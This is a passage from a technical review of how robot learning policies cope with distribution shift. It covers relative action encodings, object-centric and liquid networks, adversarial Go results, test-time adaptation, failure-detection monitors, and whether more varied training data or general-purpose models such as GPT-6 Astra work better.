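| Episode-relative | 50 | 25 |
| Chunk-relative | 20 | 20 |

The absolute policy moved so dangerously in the unfamiliar conditions that the researchers stopped the test and scored it as 0. It also did badly in familiar conditions, which suggests that absolute readings made the task harder to learn. The chunk-relative policy did no worse in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones, but it was less precise overall. With so few runs per policy, the 5-point difference between the two relative encodings in unfamiliar conditions is weak evidence that either is better.

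Subtraction works here because the rails are straight. Moving 20 cm upward is the same motion at any height, but turning an elbow joint by 20° moves the hand in a different direction depending on the posture. Alvarez and colleagues leave such joints to later work. The episode-relative encoding also discards where the robot started relative to the bottle, so the policy has to get that from the images.

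For grippers that move freely, *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) expresses the planned path relative to the hand's current position and orientation. The images are also relative to the hand because the cameras are mounted on the wrist, so moving the robot's base during a task doesn't affect performance.

### Separating what to do from where

Other designs divide the information inside the policy. w²VLA, from Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, receives an instruction in two parts, a skill such as "rotate" and an object such as "carrot". A frozen vision-language model compares the object's name with every patch of the image, which produces a heatmap of where the object is. The heatmap and the skill then change the policy's internal state h one after the other:

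h′ = γ ⊙ h + β

The network computes γ and β from the heatmap in the first step and from the skill in the second. The policy also receives ordinary visual features, but training hides them half the time so that the policy learns to rely on the heatmap and the skill.

The researchers trained policies on pairs such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, with 16 demonstrations of each, and then tested them with the objects swapped. Each run could earn one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. On the swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7% of the points and π0.5 scored 38.2%. Choosing the right object alone earns 33%, so π0.5 rarely performed the right skill and usually repeated the motion it had learned for that object. When the visual features weren't hidden, w²VLA's score in one of the four scenarios fell from 94.4% to 58.3%, so the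 division into two signals isn't enough on its own.

Tsagkas and colleagues also trained one w²VLA policy on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on *LIBERO-Plus*. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| Change | Success | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | – |
| Wording | 88.6 | 0.0 |
| Image noise | 88.1 | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5 | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 1.6 |
| Object layout | 67.3 | 21.3 |
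| Starting posture | 59.9 | 28.7 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 78.8 |

The small losses need a qualification. The vision-language model couldn't recognise some of LIBERO's crude objects, so the researchers took the heatmaps from the simulator's record of where each object appears, which noise and darkness couldn't corrupt. Similarly, a separate planner turned reworded instructions back into the same two-part commands before they reached the policy.

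When the camera moved, the heatmap still located the object correctly in the image, but the policy failed in about nine runs out of ten. The heatmap lies on the grid of image patches, and the policy had learned which arm motion goes with each patch only for the training camera's position. The design protects the policy from changes in how an object looks, but nothing in it relates the image to the robot. π0.5, which has no such design but was trained on far more varied robot data, still succeeded in 72.0% of runs with a moved camera. Tsagkas and colleagues propose converting the heatmap into 3D robot coordinates, which would require depth and calibration, as in Adapt3R.

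### One slot per object

Object-centric policies divide the image by object rather than by what and where. The two encoders that held up best in the real-robot tests by Chapin and colleagues work this way. They compress DINOv2's 196 patch features into ten vectors called slots. A softmax divides each patch among the slots according to how well each slot matches it. With just two slots, match scores of 3 and 1 would give them 88% and 12% of the patch. After a few rounds, each slot tends to represent one object or part of the background. A new tablecloth should then change mainly the tablecloth's slot and leave the cup's unchanged.

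The encoder whose slots were trained on ordinary photographs gave a 48% success rate on the real arm in familiar conditions. Training on a mixture of three robot datasets raised this to 56%, but training on any one of them gave only 26% to 45%. Variety in the pretraining images evidently mattered more than whether they showed robots.

The number of slots limits what the policy can represent. On a crowded table, two objects may share a slot, and the action head then receives a blend of their features. Chapin and colleagues identify this merging as a main cause of failure. They also tested a policy that outlines objects with a separate segmentation model, and it failed to learn the tasks. But they gave this policy each object's appearance and not its position, so this wasn't a fair test of segmentation.

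### Liquid neural networks

Liquid networks change the neuron itself. In an ordinary continuous-time neuron, the activity x fades at a fixed rate set by a time constant τ. In a liquid neuron, the input also changes the rate:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here f is a small learned function of the input and the current activity, and A is a learned constant. If f stays constant, x settles at f·A/(1/τ + f) in a time proportional to 1/(1/τ + f). With τ = 1 second and A = 1, x settles at 0.5 with a time constant of half a second when f is 1, and at 0.9 with a time constant of a tenth of a second when f is 9. The neuron can therefore respond quickly to some inputs and average others over time.

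In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained drones to fly to a target by imitating recorded flights, then tested them in surroundings very different from those in training. They reported that, of the network types they compared, only liquid networks remained robust. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), liquid policies trained in one simulated indoor scene also flew a real drone outdoors. That method also used a photorealistic simulator and specially designed demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to the network type alone.

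Nothing in the equation makes the neuron insensitive to trees or buildings, so this robustness is an experimental finding, not a built-in invariance like that of *EquiVLA*'s action head.

### Changing the network in Go programs

In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, a small transformer did better than a convolutional network in unfamiliar conditions. The type of network made much less difference for Go programs that face a determined opponent. KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, can lose to an adversary that amateurs beat easily. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it.

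KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional layers might be the cause. Because they work locally, the network could have learned a rule for judging a group's safety that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. It reached the level of top human players when it searched enough positions per move. They then fine-tuned the original adversary against it, and the transformer lost 78% of games even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. With a smaller search, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer.

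The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of this weakness, but it doesn't imply that the type of network is irrelevant to accidental shifts like a bumped camera. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid the weakness. In a separate 2024 study that they cite, a hybrid of the two network types was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. The main remaining cause they suspect is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and may rarely have to defend a ring.

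## Can a deployed policy adapt to a shift or detect that it is failing?

Most of the remedies discussed so far prepare a policy before deployment, when no one knows what will change. Once deployed, the robot receives images from the new conditions but no rewards or expert actions to learn from. Test-time adaptation methods therefore take their learning signal from data the robot already records.

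### Learning from its own movements

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, used the robot's own actions as labels. Their method, PAD, works as follows:

1. During training, the encoder feeds two heads. RL trains the action head, while a second head receives the features of two successive images and learns to predict the action the robot took between them.
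2. After deployment, the robot acts and records the images before and after. It knows which action it took, so the second head's correct answer costs nothing.
3. The second head's error produces one small update to that head and to the encoder.
4. The action head, which never changes, chooses the next action from the updated features. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

Suppose the encoder outputs the gripper's position in centimetres and the second head subtracts one position from the next. If dim light halves the encoder's output, the head predicts 1 cm when the arm moves 2 cm, and training on that error pushes the output back up. But if some other change adds 3 cm to every position, the head still predicts 2 cm, so there is no error to learn from and the arm keeps missing by 3 cm. A real prediction head can use more than differences, but it also can't correct feature errors that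 don't affect its prediction.

PAD outperformed the same policy without updates in 31 of 36 environments. In one test, a policy trained only in simulation had to push a cube to a target with a real robot arm. On a patterned cloth, which also increased friction, PAD raised the success rate from 64% to 88% (from 16 to 22 of 25 runs). Under moving disco lights, it raised the rate from 72% to 84%.

Whether PAD helps depends on the prediction task. In a maze game, it helped under all four visual changes when the second head learned to predict how far an image had been rotated. When the head predicted actions instead, updating made the agent worse under all four, and under new lighting its average score fell from 239 to −460. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the prediction task must depend on the same features as the main task. A deployed robot can't check this without a reward.

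### Matching new features to old ones

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents ILA, a method intended to undo representation drift directly. Before deployment, the robot moves at random in the training environment, and ILA stores the resulting features. The robot then moves at random in the new environment. A discriminator network learns to tell the new features from the stored ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable and the action head stays frozen. A second objective trains the encoder so that its features change from step to step as the stored ones did.

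The table gives average returns over nine simulated control tasks for agents trained with an improved version of DrQ.

| Change | No adaptation | ILA | ILA without the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 208 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the discriminator, since removing the second objective instead of the discriminator made little difference. The gain is smallest when the camera has moved. In a comparison on a different type of agent, PAD raised the return with a new background from 213 to 279 and ILA raised it to 425, compared with 835 in the training environment.

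ILA also transferred a reaching policy from simulation to a real arm. Before adaptation, the arm kept moving to the edge of the table wherever the target was, and it succeeded in 15% of 20 runs. After adaptation, it succeeded in about 90%. Adapting requires a period of random movement in the new setting, which is harmless above an empty table but could spill a full cup nearby. More updates didn't always improve performance, so an operator has no clear rule for when to stop.

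### When the mix of situations changes

ILA assumes that the robot meets similar situations in both environments. Suppose the cup was on the left in half of the training scenes and on the right in the rest, but at the new table it is on the right 90% of the time. To reproduce the old mix of features, the encoder must produce "left" features for a cup on the right in at least 40% of the new scenes. The frozen action head then sends the arm the wrong way in those scenes, so matching the old mix more closely makes the policy worse.

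Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for problems with two possible answers:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the old and new conditions, d_Y is the distance between the old and new mixes of correct answers, and d_Z is the distance between the old and new features. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Perfect matching makes d_Z zero, which leaves the full difference in answers as unavoidable error. For the cup, the formula guarantees a combined error of only about 7%, far less than the 40% from direct counting, but it also covers partial matches. It holds even if the old and new conditions have separate encoders, as in ILA.

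An equal mix doesn't guarantee success. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old and new features match perfectly but the two answers are swapped, so any rule that is right in the old conditions is wrong in the new ones.

They also trained digit classifiers to match features between datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new dataset rose in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ between datasets. Such differences are ordinary for a robot, because people at a new site may keep their cups somewhere else.

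### Adapting a VLA while it works

PAD and ILA were developed when policies were small and trained for one task. *TTT-VLA* (2026) argues that PAD's design and conclusions don't carry over directly to modern VLAs. It adapts only a latent prompt, a small set of learned vectors that the VLA receives as extra input. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues RL during the task. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and guides the VLA with stored segments of its own successful runs.

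Action chunks offer another source of labels. A VLA may predict six actions, execute three and then predict again from a new image. The three unused actions cover the same moments as the first three of the new chunk. If fog reaches the camera in between, the unused actions were still predicted from a clear image. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SALT, which trains the policy to reproduce those actions from the foggy image. SALT then predicts the chunk again, and the unused actions from that prediction become the next target. It starts updating when the visual features jump by more than they do in normal runs.

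The table gives average success rates in percent on ten long LIBERO tasks, with fog or one of four kinds of blur starting partway through the run.

| Method | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.9 | 58.7 |
| Matching activation statistics | 44.5 | 60.4 |
| Choosing the chunk closest to the earlier plan | 46.0 | 63.1 |
| Training on the current prediction | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| SALT | 53.2 | 66.0 |

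Matching activation statistics, the method in this test most similar to ILA, gained less than two points. For GR00T N1.7, choosing among candidate chunks without changing any weights achieved more than half of SALT's gain. On a real robot arm, SALT raised a task-progress score from 0.46 to 0.61 under digital blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 with the lights switched off or a camera covered with mesh.

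The labels must be timed accurately, since shifting the unused actions by as few as four steps removed the whole benefit. SALT also made almost no difference when the images were corrupted from the start, because there was then no plan from a clear image. It can therefore help with some shifts that begin during a run, but not with one already present at the start, such as a camera moved overnight. It also relies on the old plan still being right. If the cup moves, the unused actions point to where it used to be.

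Updating a deployed policy is risky because the update changes the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether it helps. *VANE* reduces this risk by updating a copy of its latent prompts. The robot keeps acting with the old prompts while the software compares how well each version predicts features of the images that follow. The software switches to the new prompts only if they predict those features better.

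On the four WidowX tasks, the full system succeeded in 70.7% of runs without adaptation, 70.3% when it applied updates immediately and 71.2% when it tested them first. The paper's headline gain of 3.2 points compares that last figure with 68.0% for a simpler system that also adapted, so most of the gain was present without adaptation. With a single prompt, adopting every proposed update gave 67.3% and testing them first gave 69.0%, which is clearer evidence that the test filters out bad updates. On the Google Robot tasks, tested updates changed success by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, depending on the version of the system.

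### Inferring friction and load from motion

A camera may not show that a robot's load has changed, but the robot's recent motion contains information about the load, because a joint carrying a heavy load moves less than usual in response to the same command. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this in Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method they developed for a four-legged robot. RMA has two stages of training, both in simulation.

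In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 values describing the situation, including friction, the load and its position, and the strength of each motor. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, z, and the policy learns through RL to walk using z and the robot's state. A real robot has no access to the 17 values, so the second stage trains an adaptation module to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The training data come from runs in which the robot acts on the module's own imperfect estimates, for the same reason that DAgger collects states that the learner itself visits. After deployment, the weights stay fixed. The module updates its estimate of z ten times a second, and the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second.

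In simulated tests, the variants succeeded in the following percentages of runs:

| Information given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| True z | 76.2 |
| Estimated z (RMA) | 73.5 |
| None, trained on varied physics | 62.4 |
| Estimates of the 17 facts themselves | 56.5 |

Estimating z worked better than estimating the facts, probably because different combinations of facts can produce the same motion and require the same response, so the policy can respond correctly without distinguishing between them.

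The test ranges were barely wider than the training ranges, with loads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, so these figures mostly measure performance in conditions close to those in training. The real robot was tested further outside those conditions. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs, walked on sand and mud without a failure, and carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although the simulator had included neither soft ground nor loads that heavy. Each indoor result comes from at most five trials.

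Kumar and colleagues nevertheless write that training should cover the situations the robot will meet. Outside that range, the module still outputs eight numbers, but nothing ensures that they lead to a suitable response. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks caught several of its legs. Inferring conditions from motion also requires some motion first, so a robot may drop a slippery cup before it has collected half a second of evidence.

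### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

If a policy can't adapt, it would help to know when it is about to fail. The drift measures described earlier detect unfamiliar input, but a policy may succeed despite an unfamiliar tablecloth and still drop a cup in a scene like those in training. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times under seven kinds of shift, and it succeeded in 751 runs. An alarm that went off at every shift would have been unnecessary in more than half of these runs.

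Their monitor therefore has two stages. First, a classifier predicts from the opening image and the instruction whether the input is unfamiliar and which of the seven kinds of shift is present. For unfamiliar inputs, a second model then estimates the risk of failure from the kind of shift, the size and smoothness of the robot's actions so far, and an average of OpenVLA's hidden states.

Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. On tasks left out of its training, VLA-Scope scored 0.945 for detecting a shift but only 0.850 for predicting failure once the policy had taken 60 of a maximum of 220 actions. Without the hidden states, its score for predicting failure fell to 0.791.

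The first stage flagged every moved camera but only 61% of changed layouts. It also checks only once, so it misses later changes, and any run it classes as familiar gets no risk score. The classifiers were trained on the same seven kinds of shift used in the test, so their response to any other kind is untested.

### Why a high AUROC may not make a usable alarm

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on one layer's activations to recognise steps shortly before a failure.

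Within failed runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. When the camera image shook instead, its AUROC was 0.689. With normal images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of 100 normal runs, but most runs don't contain three separate failures.

The figures are compatible because AUROC compares one step before a failure with one ordinary step, so it doesn't reflect how much more common ordinary steps are. Suppose a run has 400 steps, 15 of them just before a failure. A threshold that catches 14 of those 15 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 19 false flags. In a successful run of the same length, all 20 flags would be false. The probe's average precision (the share of flagged steps that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was only 0.352.

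The 0.972 is also a generous estimate. It comes only from failed runs, where the steps before a failure tend to come late, so a predictor that used only elapsed time might also score well. Training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separability after the fact and do not claim to predict failures in new episodes.

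A third shift, in colour, produced no failures in 100 runs, so the probe could not be scored on it. That result is hard to believe because the policy failed 43 times from the same starting positions with normal colours, and it may point to an error in the colour-shift runs.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the false alarm rate stays within a chosen limit. In the simplest version, an engineer records 99 successful runs, sorts their highest risk scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the threshold. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This limit applies to whole runs, which is what an operator cares about, and it holds even if the risk score is poor at predicting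 failure.

FAIL-Detect applies this idea to robot policies and needs no recorded failures. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the method treats failure as a departure from successful runs and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies during the task.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Mahato and Ren warn that a change in deployment conditions can break this assumption. If a green tablecloth raises the risk score in every run, including successful ones, the alarm could go off every time. The guarantee is then weakest under the shifts for which people want a monitor. Restoring it requires successful runs under the new conditions. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

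### Adapting, stopping or asking for help

Adapting saves a person's time, but it takes computation and may make the policy worse. With SALT, the robot waits at each new chunk for five small updates and a fresh prediction. Adaptation makes the most sense when the robot has a trustworthy target, such as a plan made before the lights went out, or when training in simulation has already covered the change, as in RMA.

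Stopping ends the current run and is safe only in some situations. A robot arm above a table can freeze, but a walking robot halfway down a staircase may fall if it stops. When mistakes are harmless, the robot can detect a failed grasp and try again without ending the run, as ProbeAct does.

Each request for help interrupts a person, so the number of false alarms matters. At 3.32 warnings per run, a robot that does 200 runs a day would interrupt its operator 664 times a day. If a valid limit kept false alarms to 5% of successful runs, those runs would cause at most about ten interruptions a day. KnowNo, another method that Mahato and Ren cite, calibrates when a language-model planner should ask for help.

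If help always prevents the failure, a robot should ask for it when the probability of failure times the resulting loss exceeds the loss from asking. If cleaning up a broken cup takes 20 minutes and calling for help takes one, the robot should call once the risk of breaking the cup exceeds 5%. This rule works only if a failure score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of failure, which AUROC doesn't measure. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the robot ask too late.

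If somebody moved the camera overnight, the best choice is probably to ask a person for help. SALT has no earlier plan to use, and ILA gained least on this kind of shift. VLA-Scope detected every moved camera in its test from the first image, though a ten-centimetre bump may be harder to detect than the moves tested. The person can then put the stand back or record one demonstration per task for a one-shot feature correction.

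## Does more varied training data work better than changing the representation?

If someone might move a robot's camera after deployment, a team could first collect demonstrations from many camera positions. The new position would then resemble those in the policy's training data. On this view, distribution shift is a shortage of data, and the remedy is to widen the training distribution until it covers every situation the robot will meet.

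With more varied training data, nobody has to decide which features should stay the same or how the network should represent a cup. Ordinary training also penalises a shortcut once the data contain enough cases where it gives the wrong action.

### Variety from a simulator

Training data is easiest to vary in simulation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. With enough variation in the simulator, the network may handle real images as just another variation. Engineers later randomised masses, friction and motor strength in the same way.

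Training on randomised physics has a drawback if the policy can't identify the current physics, because it must then use one compromise for all conditions. This is why Kumar and colleagues' walking robot did better when it also estimated the current conditions.

### Which kind of variety counts

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of variety on real robots. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations, trained policies on different numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations, and ran more than 15,000 tests. The score in new environments and with new objects roughly followed a power law:

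1 − S = β · N^(−α)

S is the policy's score, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of training environments or objects. The constants α and β depend on the task. Suppose α is 0.5 and a policy scores 0.6 after training in 8 environments, which is 0.4 short of a perfect score. Recording training data in four times as many environments halves that gap, so the policy would score 0.8 with 32 environments, 0.9 with 128 and 0.95 with 512.

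Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, so a team with time for 1,000 demonstrations would do better to spread them over many rooms. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies on two tasks, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. But each policy learned only one task, and the camera was mounted on the gripper, so the study doesn't cover what happens when a fixed camera watching the scene gets bumped.

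*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also finds that variety of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations per task, but that not all variety helps. Policies transferred well to a new robot without pretraining on several kinds of robot, and differences between demonstrators, especially in speed, made learning harder. Variety can even create a shortcut, as when Xing and colleagues gave each task its own viewpoint. New viewpoints help most when each appears with many tasks and object positions.

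### Homes outside the training data

The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data that included about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in about 100 homes, as well as data from other robots and from the web (*π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization*, 2025). These other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in the training data.

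Robots were scored mainly on their progress through the steps of a task, so putting away half the dishes earned partial credit. In mock homes, the score rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, π0.5 did about as well as a version whose training data included the test homes. This is good evidence for the data view because it suggests that data from the test home adds little once the training homes are varied enough.

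Homes differ in layout, light, furniture and objects all at once, so the result doesn't show which kinds of change π0.5 tolerates. Its robustness also may not last through further training. After fine-tuning on LIBERO's fixed viewpoint, π0.5 failed more than half the time under large camera moves.

Three homes are also a small sample. If a policy fails badly in one home in ten, there is a 73% chance that three randomly chosen homes include none of the bad ones. With 30 homes, the chance is about 4%. In September 2026, the company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes. An average over homes is still a poor measure of how a policy handles a particular change, such as a camera knocked out of place, unless the testers make that change on purpose.

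### A car on ice

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, made a more controlled test of coverage. Their policies steer a simulated car along a planned path. The realistic simulator they used, BeamNG.tech, managed only about two steps per second during RL, so they built a faster substitute:

1. A person drove for eight hours in BeamNG.tech, half of it on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice.
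2. A network learned from these recordings to predict the car's next movement.
3. The policies practised with the network in place of the simulator, at about 6,000 steps per second.
4. The finished policies drove in BeamNG.tech without further training, on a 2.8 km race track with seven patches of ice.

The table gives the average share of the track, in percent, that the car completed before losing control. Each figure comes from ten runs.

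| Network used for practice | Practice on asphalt only | Practice on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics equations with learned corrections | 40.4 | 83.4 |
| Transformer without physics equations | 19.0 | 58.7 |

Training on ice greatly improved results with both networks, and built-in physics was not a substitute for it. But including a condition in training doesn't guarantee that the policy will perform well in it. In a separate test on turns from recorded traffic, with ice appearing after three seconds, training on ice raised success only from 27.5% to 39.0% with the transformer and from 18.0% to 19.5% with the physics-based network. Some of those turns may be impossible on ice at the planned speed.

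The policies had no memory. Gu, Chitta and colleagues suggest that a module for inferring conditions from history, like the one in RMA, may be unnecessary if training is varied enough. They didn't train a policy with such a module, so we don't know whether it would have done better. Ice also suits a policy without memory, because a skid shows up immediately in the car's sideways speed and rate of turn. A heavy load may not show up in a single reading of a robot's joints, and the history helped in that case.

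The inputs mattered too. On plain asphalt, one policy's average distance from the path rose from 9 cm to 50 cm when a single speed replaced its separate inputs for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. More training can't teach a policy to react to a skid if its inputs don't show the skid.

With the physics-based network, telling the policy which surface the car was on also reduced the distance completed, from 83.4% to 28.8%. Without that label, the policy had to respond to the skid itself. The researchers suspect that with the label, it learned to rely on how the network behaved for each surface, which didn't match the car's behaviour in BeamNG.tech.

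### Both remedies on the same test

A few of the earlier experiments allow a direct comparison. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 with moved cameras and for ACT passing a cube from one arm to the other after the researchers removed the surrounding cubes.

| Test | Original training | More varied data | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, *LIBERO-Plus* camera changes, wrist camera masked | 16.8 | 79.8 | 87.2, adding a consistency term to the same data |
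| π0.5, large camera moves | 45.0 | 86.2 | 92.5, redrawing the images |
| ACT, surrounding cubes removed | 23 | 91 | 82, masking features |

Varied data recovered most of the lost performance in all three tests. The two remedies that did better also depended on varied data. The consistency term requires matched images from several cameras, and Heo and colleagues used more than 31,000 views to train a separate network that redraws the images, rather than training the policy on varied views.

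Redrawing the images, which leaves the policy unchanged, improved π0.5 for small camera moves, while fine-tuning it on many viewpoints made it slightly worse. The fine-tuned policy had to handle many viewpoints with one network, and apparently lost some accuracy near the original viewpoint.

Built-in geometry didn't make up for having too few training views, either. π0 with CamVLA, trained with cameras 45° apart, did worse than plain π0 trained with cameras 15° apart.

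### Paying for variety

How much variety is worth adding to the training data depends on when an engineer learns about the shift. If a camera has moved once and will stay in its new position, training a correction on one demonstration per task takes much less work than collecting data from every possible viewpoint. If cameras will stand in a different place at each of 1,000 sites, repeating that correction for every site and task soon takes a lot of work, and varied training data becomes more attractive.

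Training data can't feasibly cover every combination of conditions. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. An engineer could include every value at least once in ten recordings by changing all five factors together, but whether that is enough depends on how well the network handles combinations it wasn't trained on. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes harmed performance more than expected from their separate effects.

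Training data can also miss rare conditions. If one home in a thousand has a glass table that causes depth-camera errors, a random sample of 100 training homes has about a 90% chance of including no such home. A team that knows about glass tables can add some, but it can't add a condition nobody has thought of. Data that greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT+ on *LIBERO-Plus* gave it almost no gain on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

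One advantage of built-in calculations over more varied training data is that, with depth measurements and a known camera position, software can locate a cup even from a viewpoint that nobody planned for. But these calculations don't help with a glass table or a cup that slips.

### Data act through the representation

More data can change a policy's behaviour only by changing its weights, which changes its features or how the policy uses them. Adding data can therefore have nearly the same effect as changing the representation directly. In the four-weight example of an equivariant policy, a second demonstration with the cup straight ahead would have determined the same two weights as the built-in symmetry did.

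In a large network, the equivalence does not hold away from the training data. Suppose two policies both reach the cup from ten training viewpoints. One infers the camera's position from the base of the arm and corrects for it. The other has learned a separate relation between image and motion for each viewpoint. Their training losses can be equal, but only the first can be expected to succeed from an eleventh viewpoint far from the other ten. A method that changes the representation is useful if it makes the first solution more likely with the same amount of data.

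The benefit of varied data also depends on a good choice of representation. In the best-known study in favour of varied data, Lin and colleagues found that their policies worked well only when the visual encoder was both pretrained and fully fine-tuned. Enlarging the encoder also helped, but enlarging the part that generates actions did not.

A fair comparison would test more varied data against a different objective or architecture, with the same total budget for demonstrations and computation. Most of the comparisons above give one side extra images, calibration or a separately trained network, so they can't show which approach works better for the same budget.

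### General-purpose models as robot policies

If breadth of training matters most, a model trained on a large part of the world's text and images should cope best with unfamiliar scenes. OpenAI acted on a similar idea in November 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups because its general-purpose models had proved directly usable for controlling robots.

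The main example is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of runs on a simulated manipulation benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the same figure for Astra with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% for Astra controlling the robot directly. If these figures are right, part of the lead comes from the software around the model.

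Astra also led on RoboLab, another simulated benchmark. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% success for Astra with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. The best specialised model reached 42.9% and π0.5 reached 28.0%, but the comparison doesn't control for the cost of running the models.

Leading on a benchmark does not show that a policy is robust to changed conditions. Astra had no lead on *LIBERO-Plus*, which deliberately varies the test conditions. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 83.5% for Astra over 400 runs, compared with a published 83.9% for π0.5 and 85.5% for the best policy they re-tested. Astra needed no training on the tasks, but its prompt included a demonstration of each one, recorded under different conditions.

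The success rate depended heavily on the form of the demonstration. On five difficult tasks, with 50 runs per condition, Astra succeeded in 64% of runs both without a demonstration and with a series of video frames. Written steps raised the rate to 78%, and frames, written steps and recorded motions together raised it to 86%. Giving only the first and last frames lowered it to 46%, perhaps because the demonstrated scene differed from the current one.

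Astra also did better when given the camera's position and optical properties, with success on four tasks rising from 47.5% to 60.0%. Providing exact depth maps with the images gave 67.5%. Each condition had 40 runs, so the first gain amounts to five extra successes and its size is uncertain. Still, it suggests that broad training hasn't removed the need to relate the image to the robot.

Astra's larger weakness was precise movement. It succeeded in 11.1% of runs on a set of tasks built by Zhou and colleagues that are easy to understand but require exact alignment and coordinated turning. On real robots it was reliable at simple picking and placing, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. In a small pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), it placed a square on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task.

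A general-purpose model can also write the control program instead of choosing each movement, as in Nvidia's ASPIRE. After a failure, the agent checks whether the program misidentified the object, chose a bad grasp or planned an impossible path, then edits the program and tries again. It saves working solutions as reusable skills. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) that ASPIRE with Astra succeeded on 99% of 80 tasks from *LIBERO-PRO*, the benchmark on which ordinary policies kept reaching for old locations.

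Both representation and broad training contributed to that result. A program that locates the object in each run and computes a path to it shouldn't return to where the object used to be. The agent can also practise and debug, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of a policy that has to succeed on its first attempt.

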